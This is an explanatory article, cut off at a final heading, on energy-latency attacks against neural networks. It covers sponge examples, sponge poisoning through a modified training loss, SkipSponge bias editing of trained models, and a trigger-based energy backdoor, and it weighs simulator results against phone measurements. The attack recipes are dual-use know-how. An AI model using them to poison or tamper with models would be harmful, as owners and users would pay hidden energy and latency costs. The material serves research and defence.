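# Defences against energy-increasing attacks on neural networks: regularisation, activation monitoring and the limits of detection

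## Why does the number of zeros in a network affect its energy use?

An energy-increasing attack on a neural network manipulates its inputs, training or parameters to raise the energy or time it needs per answer. The answers may hardly change. Some chips and software save energy by skipping multiplications in which one of the two numbers is zero. Many networks produce large numbers of zeros, so much of the arithmetic can be skipped. One family of attacks turns those zeros into small non-zero numbers, so the hardware has to carry out the multiplications it would otherwise skip.

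### Where the zeros come from

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (its bias), and outputs the result. Training sets the weights and biases, which are called the network's parameters, and they normally stay fixed afterwards. The number a neuron outputs for a given input is its activation, which changes from one input to the next.

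Image classifiers rely mostly on convolution. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the picture and computes one weighted sum at each position. The sum tends to be large where the picture resembles the pattern in the kernel and small where it is blank. The sums from one kernel make up a channel.

In many of these networks, the next step is batch normalisation, a rescaling that *Batch Normalization* (2015) introduced to speed up training. After training, each channel has a running mean μ and a running variance v, which describe its usual values, and a scale γ and a shift β, which the network learns along with its weights.

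The network then applies ReLU, the function max(0, x), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Müller and Quiring (2024), in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, observe that almost all zeros in vision models arise at this step. Activation sparsity is the share of activations that are exactly zero, and activation density is the share that are nonzero.

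A network without ReLU may have almost no zeros for an attack to remove. *SparSEEty* (2026), a study of systems that run large language models, profiled models with ReLU or its squared variant and found that a neuron was active, on average, for 1.48% to 25.65% of tokens (the word pieces the model reads and writes). With other activation functions, the share of exact zeros is typically negligible unless an engineer retrains the model with ReLU or sets its smallest activations to zero at run time.

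### Zero-skipping

A layer with the activations 0, 1.2, 0, 0.4, 2.1, 0, 0.3, 0.9, 0 and 1.7 has four zeros out of ten, so its sparsity is 40% and its density is 60%. If the next layer has 100 neurons, each activation is multiplied by 100 weights, which makes 1,000 multiplications. The 400 multiplications by zero always give zero, so a chip with zero-skipping omits them and performs the other 600.

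If an attacker changes two of the zeros to 0.01, the sums in the next layer barely change, but the chip has to perform 200 more multiplications. The attacks work because the chip skips a multiplication only when a number is exactly zero, and replacing a zero with a very small number has little effect on the network's answer.

Hardware can save energy on zeros through gating, skipping and compression. *Energy-Efficient ConvNets Through Approximate Computing* (2016) describes gating, in which flags mark upcoming data as zero and keep the circuitry from switching. The multiplier sits idle for a moment, which saves energy but no time. *Eyeriss v2* (2018), which presents a design for a mobile chip, explains that skipping saves both because the hardware goes straight to the next useful multiplication. The same paper also describes compression, which stores runs of zeros compactly so that the chip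 moves less data to and from memory.

These savings were large enough to influence chip design. *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a tutorial, reports that 19% to 63% of the values after ReLU are zero in AlexNet, an early image classifier, depending on the layer. It also reports that hardware that skips the weight read and the multiplication when an activation is zero cut energy use by 45%, and that hardware that also skips the cycle increased throughput 1.37-fold.

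Weights can be zero too, and engineers often prune a network to set more of them to zero. But an input affects only the activations, not the stored weights, which is why Müller and Quiring treat activation sparsity as the part open to attack.

Ordinary processors benefit less from zeros, because checking for them in software takes time. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard dense routines on graphics processors generally do not skip zeros scattered through the data. An attack on sparsity therefore requires a target that saves energy by skipping zeros, using either a specialised chip or sparse software.

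### The energy ratio

Most published figures for these attacks come from one simulator. Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) wrote it for *Sponge Examples* to estimate how much energy a network would use on an ASIC, a chip built for one kind of computation. As an input passes through the network, the simulator counts arithmetic operations and accesses to DRAM, the main memory outside the chip. It then multiplies each count by a fixed amount of energy: 3.7 picojoules for a floating-point multiplication and 1,950 picojoules, about 527 times as much, for fetching one 32-bit number from DRAM. These energy values come from published measurements of 45-nanometre technology.

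The simulator calculates the network's energy use twice, once with the savings from skipping zeros and once without them. The energy ratio is the first result divided by the second. A ratio of 1 means that skipping zeros saves no energy, and no attack can push the ratio higher.

Suppose the chip fetches each of the toy layer's 1,000 weights from DRAM once. Without skipping, the layer uses about 1.95 microjoules. If the chip skips both the fetch and the multiplication for every zero, the layer uses about 1.17 microjoules, a ratio of 0.6. If the chip skips only the multiplications and still fetches all the weights, the ratio is 0.999, so nearly all of the energy saved in this example comes from reducing memory traffic.

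*The SkipSponge Attack* (te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek, 2024), which extended the simulator to cover normalisation layers, gives good reasons for reporting the ratio instead of joules. Joules grow with model size and batch size, so they cannot be used to compare models. The paper also describes the ratio as independent of the simulator's energy assumptions, which is a slight overstatement. Doubling the energy assumed for both memory access and arithmetic leaves the ratio unchanged, but changing one relative to the other can alter it, as the toy layer shows. These points do not establish how well the simulator's results match a physical chip.

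A clean model's energy ratio also limits how much an attacker can increase its energy use. If a model starts at a ratio r, removing every zero multiplies its energy use by 1/r, so a model that saves more energy through its zeros is open to a larger increase. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, measured clean ratios between 0.627 and 0.767 for two image classifiers on three datasets. At those two ratios, the largest possible increases are 59% and 30%.

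### When does a value survive ReLU?

For a network with batch normalisation there is an exact condition for an activation to be non-zero. Batch normalisation turns a value x into

y = γ·(x − μ)/√(v + ε) + β

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. ReLU passes y only if y > 0. Subtracting β from both sides gives γ·(x − μ)/√(v + ε) > −β. The square root is positive, and γ usually is too, so multiplying by the one and dividing by the other leaves the direction of the inequality as it was. Adding μ then gives

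x > θ, with θ = μ − β·√(v + ε)/γ.

Müller and Quiring call θ the zero threshold. (If γ is negative, the inequality reverses, and the values below θ are the ones not set to zero.) All the quantities in θ are fixed once training ends, so anyone who has the model can compute every threshold without running any inputs.

Suppose μ = 0, v = 1 and γ = 1, ε is negligible, and the incoming values follow a standard normal distribution. With β = −0.5, the threshold is 0.5 and about 31% of the values exceed it. With β = 0, the threshold is 0 and 50% exceed it. Raising this one parameter by 0.5 therefore gives the next layer about 62% more non-zero activations from this channel. β acts as a bias here, and this effect makes biases an obvious target for an attacker who can edit the model.

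An attacker who can only choose the input has to change x instead, and one way is to reduce its standard deviation. If β = 0.5, then θ = −0.5, and values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 pass 69% of the time. If the standard deviation falls to 0.1, practically all of them pass, because the threshold is now five standard deviations below the mean. On a channel with θ = +0.5, the same change would let practically none pass. Müller and Quiring therefore computed the thresholds in the first ten normalisation steps of several common classifiers and found that they are more often negative than positive.

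A picture with uniform surfaces produces such narrow distributions because most kernels match no pattern in it. When Müller and Quiring gave ResNet-18, a small standard classifier, images with pixels drawn from a very narrow range, its density after ReLU averaged 0.710. The average was 0.592 for photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images.

### Sponge examples

A sponge example is an input chosen to make a neural network use more energy or time. The 2020 paper by Shumailov and colleagues presented the first such attack on machine-learning components. A sponge example has the same number of characters or pixels as an ordinary input, and the extra energy or time is used inside the network.

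The paper gives two ways of finding such inputs. A genetic algorithm starts from a pool of random sentences or images, measures the time or energy each one takes, keeps the tenth that take the most, recombines and mutates them, and repeats. It can work from measured time or energy alone, without access to the network's internals. The other method needs the network's parameters, because it uses the gradient to adjust an image's pixels so that the activations in all layers grow.

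Two quite different mechanisms hide behind the one name, and the results make sense only if they are kept apart.

An attack can also raise a language model's energy use by making it compute for longer, which has little to do with zeros. The model splits its input into tokens and produces its output one token at a time, so its work grows with both counts. Unfamiliar strings need more tokens than common words. In the paper's example, "Athazagoraphobia" takes 4 tokens, a version with one typing error takes 7, and a string of letters and slashes of the same length (16 characters) takes 16. A confusing input can also provoke a very long output. On one English-to-German translation model, sponge examples raised energy use by a factor of about 28 on a graphics processor and 31 in the simulator. The increase was much smaller for short classification tasks, in one case only 11% on the graphics processor.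 Against Microsoft's Azure translation service, 50-character inputs increased the response time from 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds, and some of the translations ran to thousands of characters.

**Fewer zeros.** An image classifier usually crops or scales every picture to a fixed size and runs the same layers each time, so there is nothing to lengthen. What remains is sparsity, and here the effect was small. These are the simulated figures from Shumailov and colleagues for ResNet-18:

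| Input | Density after ReLU | Density, whole network | Energy ratio | Energy (mJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.480 | 0.834 | 0.837 | 49.7 |
| Natural photographs | 0.596 | 0.869 | 0.871 | 51.7 |
| Sponge examples, genetic algorithm | 0.599 | 0.869 | 0.873 | 51.8 |
| Sponge examples, gradient method | 0.685 | 0.896 | 0.899 | 53.4 |

Images made with the gradient method produced 15% more non-zero values after ReLU than natural photographs did, but raised energy use by only 3%. Convolutions and normalisation steps almost never output an exact zero, so a change confined to the ReLU outputs raises the network's total number of non-zero values by a smaller percentage. Across the seven classifiers studied, energy use rose by 1% to 3%.

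Other researchers have had mixed success reproducing these results. Te Lintelo and colleagues left sponge examples out of their comparisons because the complete code was not public and they could not reproduce the published figures. Müller and Quiring wrote their own versions of both search methods and got densities that differed from the published ones by 0.038 and 0.023 on average. They did not compare energy use, but the effect on sparsity appears to be reproducible.

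These results come from translation models and image classifiers of 2020. Attackers have since gone much further with the first mechanism than with the second. Gu and colleagues cite a report that one innocuous-looking prompt made a recent language model generate tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. Attacks on sparsity have instead moved from changing the input to changing the model itself.

### Three points of attack

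The input is the easiest place for an attacker to reach, since anyone who can send a query can send a sponge example. But the attacker has to keep sending them. Cinà and colleagues point out that finding a new one for each query takes a lot of computation, and that a service that stores past queries can detect someone who reuses the same few.

Attackers can also tamper with a network during training. A company may give its data to an outside firm and receive a finished network back. In sponge poisoning, a malicious firm trains the network so that more of its neurons are active on every input, while preserving its accuracy. Processing ordinary users' inputs then takes extra energy, so the attacker doesn't need to send any inputs.

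An attacker can also alter a network's stored parameters. SkipSponge, the attack by te Lintelo and colleagues, raises bias values in a network someone else has already trained. The attacker could be an insider, or a stranger who downloads a public model, alters it and uploads it again.

An accuracy check misses all three because it tests only the network's final output. A classifier assigns the label with the largest output, and accuracy is the share of test inputs labelled correctly. Many different sets of internal activations lead to the same label. The toy layer with two zeros replaced by 0.01 would almost certainly pass, although it needs a third more multiplications. A buyer who checks a delivered network against a minimum accuracy on private test data, as in the scenario of Cinà and colleagues, will accept a poisoned model that meets the minimum.

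The check misses sponge examples for a simpler reason. It takes place before the hostile input arrives, and the model it examines is clean. The label of the hostile input doesn't help much either. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), which extends the idea to spiking networks, describes sponge examples as inputs that preserve the predicted class, but the objective that Shumailov and colleagues optimised has no term for the class. Their images can also start from random noise, which has no correct label to compare with. Gu and colleagues conclude more generally that a monitor of task quality may miss such attacks unless it also tracks something else, such as timing, repetition or a shift in the distribution of inputs.

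## How do attackers make more neurons active without losing accuracy?

A classifier can assign the same labels under many different parameter settings, so an attacker who controls training or can edit the trained network can look for a setting that produces few zero activations. Sponge poisoning does this by adding a term to the training loss, and SkipSponge does it by raising biases after training. An energy backdoor increases activity only on inputs that contain a trigger chosen by the attacker.

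### The sponge-poisoning objective

Training adjusts a network's parameters w in small steps to reduce a loss L, a number that is high when the answers are wrong. Cinà and colleagues subtract a count of active neurons from that loss:

minimise Σ L(x, y, w) − λ · Σ E(x, w)

The sum of L runs over every training image x with its label y, and the sum of E runs over a subset that the attacker chooses. E(x, w) is the number of neurons, across all layers, that are active when the network processes x. Because of the minus sign, a higher count lowers the total, so training moves towards parameters that give correct answers and few zero activations. λ sets how much accuracy the attacker will give up to make more neurons active. Training is ordinary at λ = 0, and the network starts making mistakes when λ is very high.

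The program processes the images in batches as usual but adds the extra term only for images in the chosen subset, which held 5% or 15% of the training data in the main experiments. The attack does not change the images or labels, so inspecting the training data would not reveal it.

A literal count of non-zero activations would not work as E. Training needs a slope to follow, and a literal count has none: it jumps from 0 to 1 the moment an activation leaves zero and is flat everywhere else. Cinà and colleagues therefore use a smooth approximation. For a layer with activations φ₁, φ₂ and so on, it is

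Σ φ² / (φ² + σ)

where σ is a small positive constant. Take σ = 0.0001, a value they used in several experiments. An activation of 0 contributes 0. An activation of 0.1 contributes 0.01/0.0101, or about 0.99, and an activation of 2 contributes 4/4.0001, or about 0.99998. The formula therefore counts a small activation almost as fully as one twenty times its size.

The slope of each term is 2σφ/(φ² + σ)², which is largest at φ = √(σ/3), or about 0.006 for σ = 0.0001. Nearly all of the effect is therefore on activations barely above zero. The slope is zero for an activation of exactly zero, but a channel uses the same kernel and bias at every position in every image, so a training step that raises its barely positive values can also lift some of its negative ones above zero.

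The attacker has to choose σ carefully. If σ is very small, the smooth count is nearly as abrupt as the literal one and provides little gradient for training. If σ is large compared with φ², each term is close to φ²/σ, which measures the size of an activation instead of counting it. Cinà and colleagues tried values from 0.1 down to 10⁻¹⁰ and found that the attack weakened at both ends.

### Why larger activations are not enough

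The gradient method for making sponge examples increases the L2 norm of a network's activations (the square root of the sum of their squares). This measure is less suited to training a network to activate more neurons, because a sum of squares grows fastest when large activations become larger.

In a layer with one activation of 2 and ten zeros, raising the 2 to 3 adds 5 to the sum of squares, while raising all ten zeros to 0.1 adds only 0.1. Yet a chip with zero-skipping does no extra work for the 3, while each of the ten new non-zero values requires additional multiplications. The smooth count instead rises by about 0.00001 for the larger activation and by 9.9 for the ten small ones.

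Cinà and colleagues tested the L2 version on two networks and three datasets. The resulting models used 0.75 to 1.01 times as much energy as clean ones, and energy use fell in nine of the twelve settings. The attack also reduced accuracy, most of all for VGG-16, a large image classifier. VGG-16's accuracy on face images fell from 77.1% to 18.9% when the attacker controlled 5% of the updates.

Weight decay is part of the trouble. It is a standard training penalty on the sum of the squared parameters, used to keep a network from fitting the quirks of its training images. Large activations generally require large parameters, so an attack that enlarges activations works against the penalty. An attack that raises the smooth count needs only small positive activations, which small parameters can produce.

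Raising the shift β in batch normalisation from −0.5 to +0.5 makes many more values pass ReLU, but it doesn't change the weight decay penalty, which depends on β² and is therefore the same for both values. Raising β only to 0 reduces the penalty.

Cinà and colleagues used weight decay in all of their training runs, and sponge poisoning still worked. They conjecture that the two can help each other because the network spreads its work over more neurons with smaller weights, which makes its decisions smoother. This would explain why some of their poisoned models were more accurate than the clean ones, but they did not test it separately.

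### How much energy does sponge poisoning add?

Cinà and colleagues trained ResNet-18 (about 11 million parameters) and VGG-16 (about 138 million) from scratch on CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes), GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes) and CelebA (photographs of celebrities, which they sorted into eight classes by smile, open mouth and heavy make-up). They tuned λ and σ for each combination of network and dataset on only 100 images. The table gives the results for the stronger setting, in which the attacker controlled 15% of updates. The saving from zero-skipping is the gap between the clean energy ratio and 1, and the last column shows how much of that saving the attack removed.

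| Dataset | Network | Accuracy, clean → poisoned | Energy ratio, clean → poisoned | Energy increase | Saving removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 92.3% → 90.9% | 0.749 → 0.922 | 23% | 69% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 88.0% → 87.9% | 0.689 → 0.894 | 30% | 66% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.7% → 92.9% | 0.767 → 0.967 | 26% | 86% |
| GTSRB | VGG-16 | 93.3% → 93.2% | 0.708 → 0.956 | 35% | 85% |
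| CelebA | ResNet-18 | 76.2% → 78.1% | 0.673 → 0.978 | 46% | 93% |
| CelebA | VGG-16 | 77.1% → 79.7% | 0.627 → 0.984 | 57% | 96% |

For VGG-16 on CelebA, energy use rises by 57%, close to the 59% that would result from removing every zero. The extra activity comes from ReLU and max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small area.

The share of updates the attacker controlled made little difference. With 5% instead of 15%, the increase for VGG-16 on CelebA was 56%. The value of λ mattered more. At λ = 1, the increases across the six combinations ranged from 12% to 54%, and in several cases the poisoned network was at least as accurate as the clean one.

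The low share matters in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model on their own data and send in their updates, because an attacker may control only a few of them. But Cinà and colleagues ran every experiment in a single training loop and did not test whether the effect survives when a server averages the attacker's updates with honest ones. Gu and colleagues later took the attack into that setting with EvoWeight, which targets federated learning with reconfigurable chips. It raised honest users' power consumption without affecting the model's accuracy.

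### Do the results hold up elsewhere?

Two other groups have rerun sponge poisoning, with very different results. Te Lintelo and colleagues used the original code with one fixed setting (λ = 2.5, σ = 0.0001, 5% of the data). For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they measured a 22.6% increase, close to the 22.1% that Cinà and colleagues found with 5% of updates.

Accuracy fell more in their runs, from 88% to 74% for VGG-16 on GTSRB and from 55% to 44% on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Cinà and colleagues had tuned their settings for each combination, so the difference suggests that an attacker must do the same to preserve accuracy.

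Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025) found a far smaller effect in *Energy-Latency Attacks*, a survey that also compares several attacks on the same set-up. Sponge poisoning increased the energy use of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by 0.6%. The largest increase in their four tests was 2.4%, on Tiny ImageNet with MobileNet-V2, a compact network designed for phones.

Their clean ResNet-18 had an energy ratio of 0.866 on CIFAR-10, compared with the 0.749 that Cinà and colleagues measured. This difference lowers the largest possible increase from 34% to 15%, but it cannot explain an increase of only 0.6%. A smaller λ might explain it, because the original results depended strongly on λ. Until this is settled, the 57% figure is best read as what a well-tuned attack can do to a network with many zero activations, not as a typical result.

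### SkipSponge: editing a finished network

Sponge poisoning requires control over training, whereas SkipSponge requires only a copy of the trained network, some representative images and a way to measure accuracy and energy. Te Lintelo and colleagues published the journal version of the SkipSponge paper in September 2025.

The attack raises biases in the layers that feed into ReLU. A neuron adds the same bias for every input, so raising it lifts all of the neuron's values equally, and those that were just below zero become positive. If a neuron's values before ReLU are normally distributed with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, about 16% of them are positive. Raising the bias by 0.5 increases that share to 31%, and raising it by 2 brings the share to 84%. In a network with batch normalisation, the attacker gets the same effect by raising β, the offset added after normalisation.

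The attack works because some neurons have little effect on the network's final answer, and the attacker finds them by trial and error. After each small increase to a bias, the program measures accuracy and energy use, and it undoes the change if accuracy has fallen past a chosen limit or energy use has gone down. It starts with the early layers, where each bias affects many more activations than in later layers. Te Lintelo and colleagues found that most of the energy increase came from the first few layers. Accuracy had often dropped to the limit once the program finished the first layer, which left little room for changes in later layers.

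They allowed accuracy to fall by up to five percentage points and compared the result with sponge poisoning on eight classifiers. MNIST, in the table below, is a dataset of handwritten digits.

| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after SkipSponge | Accuracy after sponge poisoning | Energy increase, SkipSponge | Energy increase, sponge poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | VGG-16 | 99% | 94% | 97% | 11.8% | 8.9% |
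| MNIST | ResNet-18 | 99% | 94% | 98% | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 91% | 89% | 86% | 4.0% | 32.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 92% | 87% | 91% | 3.0% | 22.6% |
| GTSRB | VGG-16 | 88% | 83% | 74% | 6.5% | 25.8% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 93% | 88% | 92% | 3.6% | 13.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | VGG-16 | 55% | 50% | 44% | 3.3% | 38.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 57% | 52% | 54% | 1.4% | 24.8% |

SkipSponge lowered accuracy by the full five points allowed in seven of the eight cases. For the exception, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, another table in the same paper gives 86% instead of 89%. Five points is a large loss for an attack meant to go unnoticed. A digit classifier that drops from 99% to 94% makes six times as many mistakes, and an owner who knows the original accuracy would probably notice.

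For a few models, te Lintelo and colleagues compared the attacks at equal accuracy, which is fairer. When both attacks left ResNet-18 with 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10, SkipSponge increased energy use by 2.1% and sponge poisoning by 22.6%. On MNIST, both increased it by about 6.5%. For VGG-16 on GTSRB, SkipSponge increased it by 10.9% even when it was allowed to lose 14 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 25.8% for sponge poisoning.

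SkipSponge did better than sponge poisoning on networks that produce images. Te Lintelo and colleagues attacked two generators (one alters photographs of faces, the other draws digits) and two kinds of autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it. SkipSponge raised these networks' energy use by 4.8% to 13.1%, compared with 0.1% to 7.1% for sponge poisoning. Across all the models tested, the increases ranged from 1.4% to 13.1% for SkipSponge and from 0.1% to 38.6% for sponge poisoning.

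Image-generating networks have no accuracy to measure, so the researchers scored how closely the attacked model's pictures matched those of a clean model, with 100% for identical pictures. SkipSponge stayed at 95% throughout, while sponge poisoning scored 84% on the face generator and 49% on the digit generator. The measure favours SkipSponge because SkipSponge starts from the clean model and uses the same score to decide when to stop. Sponge poisoning trains a new model, which may generate good faces that look different from the clean model's. A survey of 47 people also compared likeness rather than quality, and 87% of the answers picked the SkipSponge faces as closer to the clean model's.

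The attack needs very little data. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, it increased energy use by 4.0% when the activations were profiled with 1% of the training set (500 images). Five images were enough for a 3.3% increase. Using 5% of the training set raised the increase only to 4.5% and reduced accuracy more.

Te Lintelo and colleagues also point out that an attacker can stop SkipSponge at any chosen energy level, for instance just below a buyer's limit. They write that sponge poisoning does not allow this, but Cinà and colleagues had already described doing it by lowering λ until the model meets the buyer's requirement. This takes more work because the attacker must retrain the network for each new value of λ.

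### The energy backdoor

A model poisoned in either of these ways uses more energy on every input, so its owner may eventually notice. In *Energy Backdoor Attack to Deep Neural Networks*, Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025) tried to restrict the increase to inputs that carry a trigger. Their trigger is a ramp, a pattern whose brightness changes steadily across the picture, blended into ordinary photographs. As in sponge poisoning, the attacker has to control the training, but less than 5% of the training images carried the trigger.

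The training objective uses the same smooth count, raising it for triggered images and lowering it for clean ones, while the usual loss trains the network to label both correctly. Because one network must do both with the same neurons, it must first learn to tell the two kinds of image apart. The researchers therefore gave triggered images a temporary class of their own. They then removed that class and trained the network further until it assigned most triggered images their proper labels again.

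| Network and dataset | Energy ratio: clean model | Backdoored model, clean images | Backdoored model, triggered images | Accuracy in the same three cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.866 | 0.863 | 0.873 | 94.5%, 94.4%, 92.6% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.868 | 0.878 | 0.890 | 72.9%, 68.0%, 66.1% |
| MobileNet-V2, CIFAR-10 | 0.814 | 0.820 | 0.831 | 94.4%, 93.2%, 92.0% |
| MobileNet-V2, Tiny ImageNet | 0.807 | 0.823 | 0.832 | 72.7%, 69.4%, 60.7% |

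The trigger increased energy use in all four cases, as intended, but only by 1.1% to 1.4% compared with a clean image on the same model. Clean images differ from each other by more than that. For the backdoored ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the energy ratio of clean test images ranged from 0.846 to 0.879.

Clean images used more energy than in an untouched model in three of the four cases and slightly less in the fourth. For MobileNet-V2 on Tiny ImageNet, the backdoor raised the ratio for clean images by 0.016, and the trigger added only another 0.009. Accuracy stayed close to normal on CIFAR-10, but on Tiny ImageNet it fell by three to five points for clean images and by up to twelve for triggered ones. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues attribute this drop to the difficulty of the dataset and to the limited capacity of the two networks, which have to meet conflicting goals.

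The small effect may be partly due to the set-up as well as the backdoor. When the same group ran ordinary sponge poisoning on these networks for its survey, the poisoned models used 0.6% to 2.4% more energy than clean ones. Processing triggered images took 0.8% to 3.1% more energy than processing images in a clean model, so the backdoor increased energy use slightly more than sponge poisoning did under the same conditions.

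An attacker who can choose the input might not need a backdoor. The clean ResNet-18 models had a higher energy ratio on nearly uniform pictures (0.885 on CIFAR-10 and 0.895 on Tiny ImageNet) than the backdoored ones had on triggered photographs. On MobileNet-V2, the backdoor produced the higher ratio. A backdoor also disguises the attack, because a triggered picture still looks like an ordinary photograph, whereas a nearly uniform one is easy to recognise.

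## How large is the effect on real chips and in current models?

Almost every energy figure so far is an estimate from a simulator written by Shumailov and colleagues, which assumes that the chip skips every zero activation. A graphics processor running standard dense routines skips none of them, so the same attack would add practically nothing there. A small increase on such a processor is also hard to measure. Te Lintelo and colleagues say they used the simulator because temperature and other conditions make direct readings for image models unreliable. The physical measurements come from phones and are far less clear than the simulated ones.

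### Do chips that skip zero activations exist?

Te Lintelo and colleagues state that nobody has made a chip from any of the zero-skipping accelerator designs discussed in earlier papers on these attacks. They cite five designs (Bit Fusion, EIE, SCNN, Cnvlutin and Stripes), whose inventors tested them in simulators and estimated their size and energy use with design software. The claim may be true of those five, but it is weak evidence about the hardware on sale.

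Samsung has put such a circuit into a phone chip. *Sparsity-aware and Re-Configurable NPU Architecture for Samsung Flagship Mobile SoC* (2021) describes a neural processing unit (NPU), the part of the chip that runs neural networks. Its multipliers take advantage of zeros in the input feature maps, the activations from the previous layer. Samsung's engineers measured a finished chip made with a 5-nanometre process. One core classified 290.7 images per second with Inception-v3, a standard image classifier, and performed 13.6 trillion operations per second per watt. These are totals, so they do not show how much of the efficiency comes from skipping zeros.

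A chip labelled "sparsity-aware" is not necessarily a target, because the zeros it exploits may be in the weights. Samsung described an earlier phone chip in *An 11.5TOPS/W 1024-MAC Butterfly Structure Dual-Core Sparsity-Aware NPU*. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) report in *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* that its efficiency rises from 3.6 to 11.5 trillion operations per second per watt. The lower figure is for a network with no zero weights, and the higher is for one in which 75% of the weights are zero. A sponge example cannot reduce that gain, because it does not change the stored weights. The same applies to NVIDIA's A100, a graphics processor for data centres. Müller and Quiring note that it speeds up networks in which two of every four weights are zero.

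Skipping scattered zeros also adds overhead, because the chip must either gather the useful numbers before multiplying them or sort the results afterwards. *S2TA* (2021) argues that the extra buffers use area and energy that mobile chips can least spare. Zero activations are harder to handle than zero weights because their positions change with every input. Oh, So and colleagues (2021) point out in *Exploiting Activation Sparsity for Fast CNN Inference on Mobile GPUs* that the system has to compress the activations again each time, so most research on activation sparsity is aimed at NPUs.

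*FlexNPU* (Raha, Mathaikutty and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent accelerator, from Intel, that skips both zero weights and zero activations. On four image classifiers, it was 1.6 to 1.8 times as energy-efficient as an accelerator that skips only zero weights. If that advantage comes entirely from skipping zero activations, an attacker who removed all of them would raise energy use by 60% to 80%. The simulator gives a similar maximum increase, 59%, for the sparsest network that Cinà and colleagues tested, so its assumptions are not wildly unrealistic for a modern design. On four networks with transformer layers, the Intel accelerator ranged from no more efficient than the weight-only one to twice as efficient.

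The attacks may also be weaker on real chips than in the simulator, because phones often store activations as 8-bit integers, which have only 256 levels. If the activations range from 0 to 6, the levels are about 0.024 apart, and any value below 0.012 is rounded to zero. Sponge poisoning pushes hardest on activations of around 0.006 (at σ = 0.0001), so some of the small positive values it creates would be rounded back to zero. Raha and colleagues observe that this kind of rounding produces many zeros in ordinary networks. An attacker who expects it can aim for larger activations, but those are harder to create without changing the network's output.

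### What happened on phones?

Paul and Kourtellis (2023), in *Poster*, tested sponge poisoning on two phones, a Nexus 5 from 2013 and a Samsung S20. They trained clean and poisoned versions of ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10, converted them to a compact integer format, and ran at least 2,000 test images through each, with the battery full and the display off. They repeated every set-up 20 times. On average, the poisoned models took 13% longer and drained the battery 15% faster.

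These figures are averages over both phones, although Te Lintelo and colleagues quote them as results for low-end devices. The increase was marked on the Nexus 5 and smaller on the S20 with MobileNetV2. Processor and memory use did not differ noticeably between clean and poisoned models. If the 15% refers to a whole run, average power rose by only about 2% (1.15/1.13 ≈ 1.02), and the phone used more energy mainly because it ran for longer.

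Oddly, the older phone slowed down more. The Nexus 5 predates the AI accelerators in later phones, so it should have slowed down the least. Paul and Kourtellis do not report how many zeros remained after the conversion to integers, so it is hard to link the slowdown to activation sparsity.

Wang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that newer chips with better accelerators may be more vulnerable. They ran MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3 continuously, in flight mode with the screen dimmed, on a Snapdragon 8 Gen 1, then Qualcomm's latest phone processor, and on the older Snapdragon 845. On the newer chip, a clean MobileNetV3 used 16% of the battery and poisoned versions used 17% to 21%. They considered the results for the Snapdragon 845 inconclusive.

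Their own power logs do not support the larger figure. Energy is power multiplied by time, and the logs contain both. The table leaves out the first ten passes over the test images, which the researchers recorded separately because the phone was still heating up. All changes are relative to the clean model on the same phone, and λ is the attack strength.

| Processor | Network | λ | Battery used, clean → poisoned | Average power | Running time | Energy (power × time) |
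|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Gen 1 | MobileNetV3 | 1 | 16% → 17% | +10.3% | −9.1% | +0.3% |
| 8 Gen 1 | MobileNetV3 | 10 | 16% → 20% | +10.3% | −13.3% | −4.3% |
| 8 Gen 1 | MobileNetV3 | 20 | 16% → 21% | +11.9% | −8.8% | +2.1% |
| 8 Gen 1 | MobileNetV2 | 10 | 16% → 20% | −1.3% | +0.4% | −1.0% |
| 845 | MobileNetV3 | 1 | 16% → 18% | +0.9% | −0.3% | +0.6% |
| 845 | MobileNetV3 | 10 | 16% → 19% | +1.2% | −0.3% | +0.9% |
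| 845 | MobileNetV3 | 20 | 16% → 18% | +1.5% | −1.8% | −0.4% |
| 845 | MobileNetV2 | 10 | 14% → 16% | −3.4% | +4.5% | +0.9% |

The poisoned MobileNetV3 models drew about a tenth more power on the newer chip but finished sooner, so the energy for the same amount of work hardly changed. An attack that adds multiplications should make the network slower. A phone running at a higher clock speed would produce this pattern, and Wang and colleagues report that the chip heats up and slows down.

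The battery percentages are an unreliable measure of energy use. On the 8 Gen 1, the display showed that the clean MobileNetV3 used 16% of the battery's capacity and the most strongly poisoned one used 21%, but the logged currents imply about 23% for both. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that accurate measurement is hard because Google has restricted access to Android's low-level functions since 2018. The discharge rates from Google's analysis tool also come in coarse steps, such as 36%, 40%, 45% and 52% per hour.

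The simulator had predicted a clear effect for these networks, with an energy ratio of around 0.94 for the poisoned MobileNetV2, which means that few savings were left. But the changes in the phone logs were only about 1% on both phones, in opposite directions. Neither phone study establishes that the network ran on circuitry that skips zero activations, so these results can't show what sponge poisoning would do on Samsung's NPU. They do suggest that on an ordinary phone, differences between runs can be as large as the attack's effect, which would make the attack hard to detect from battery drain.

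### Can other researchers reproduce the original image results?

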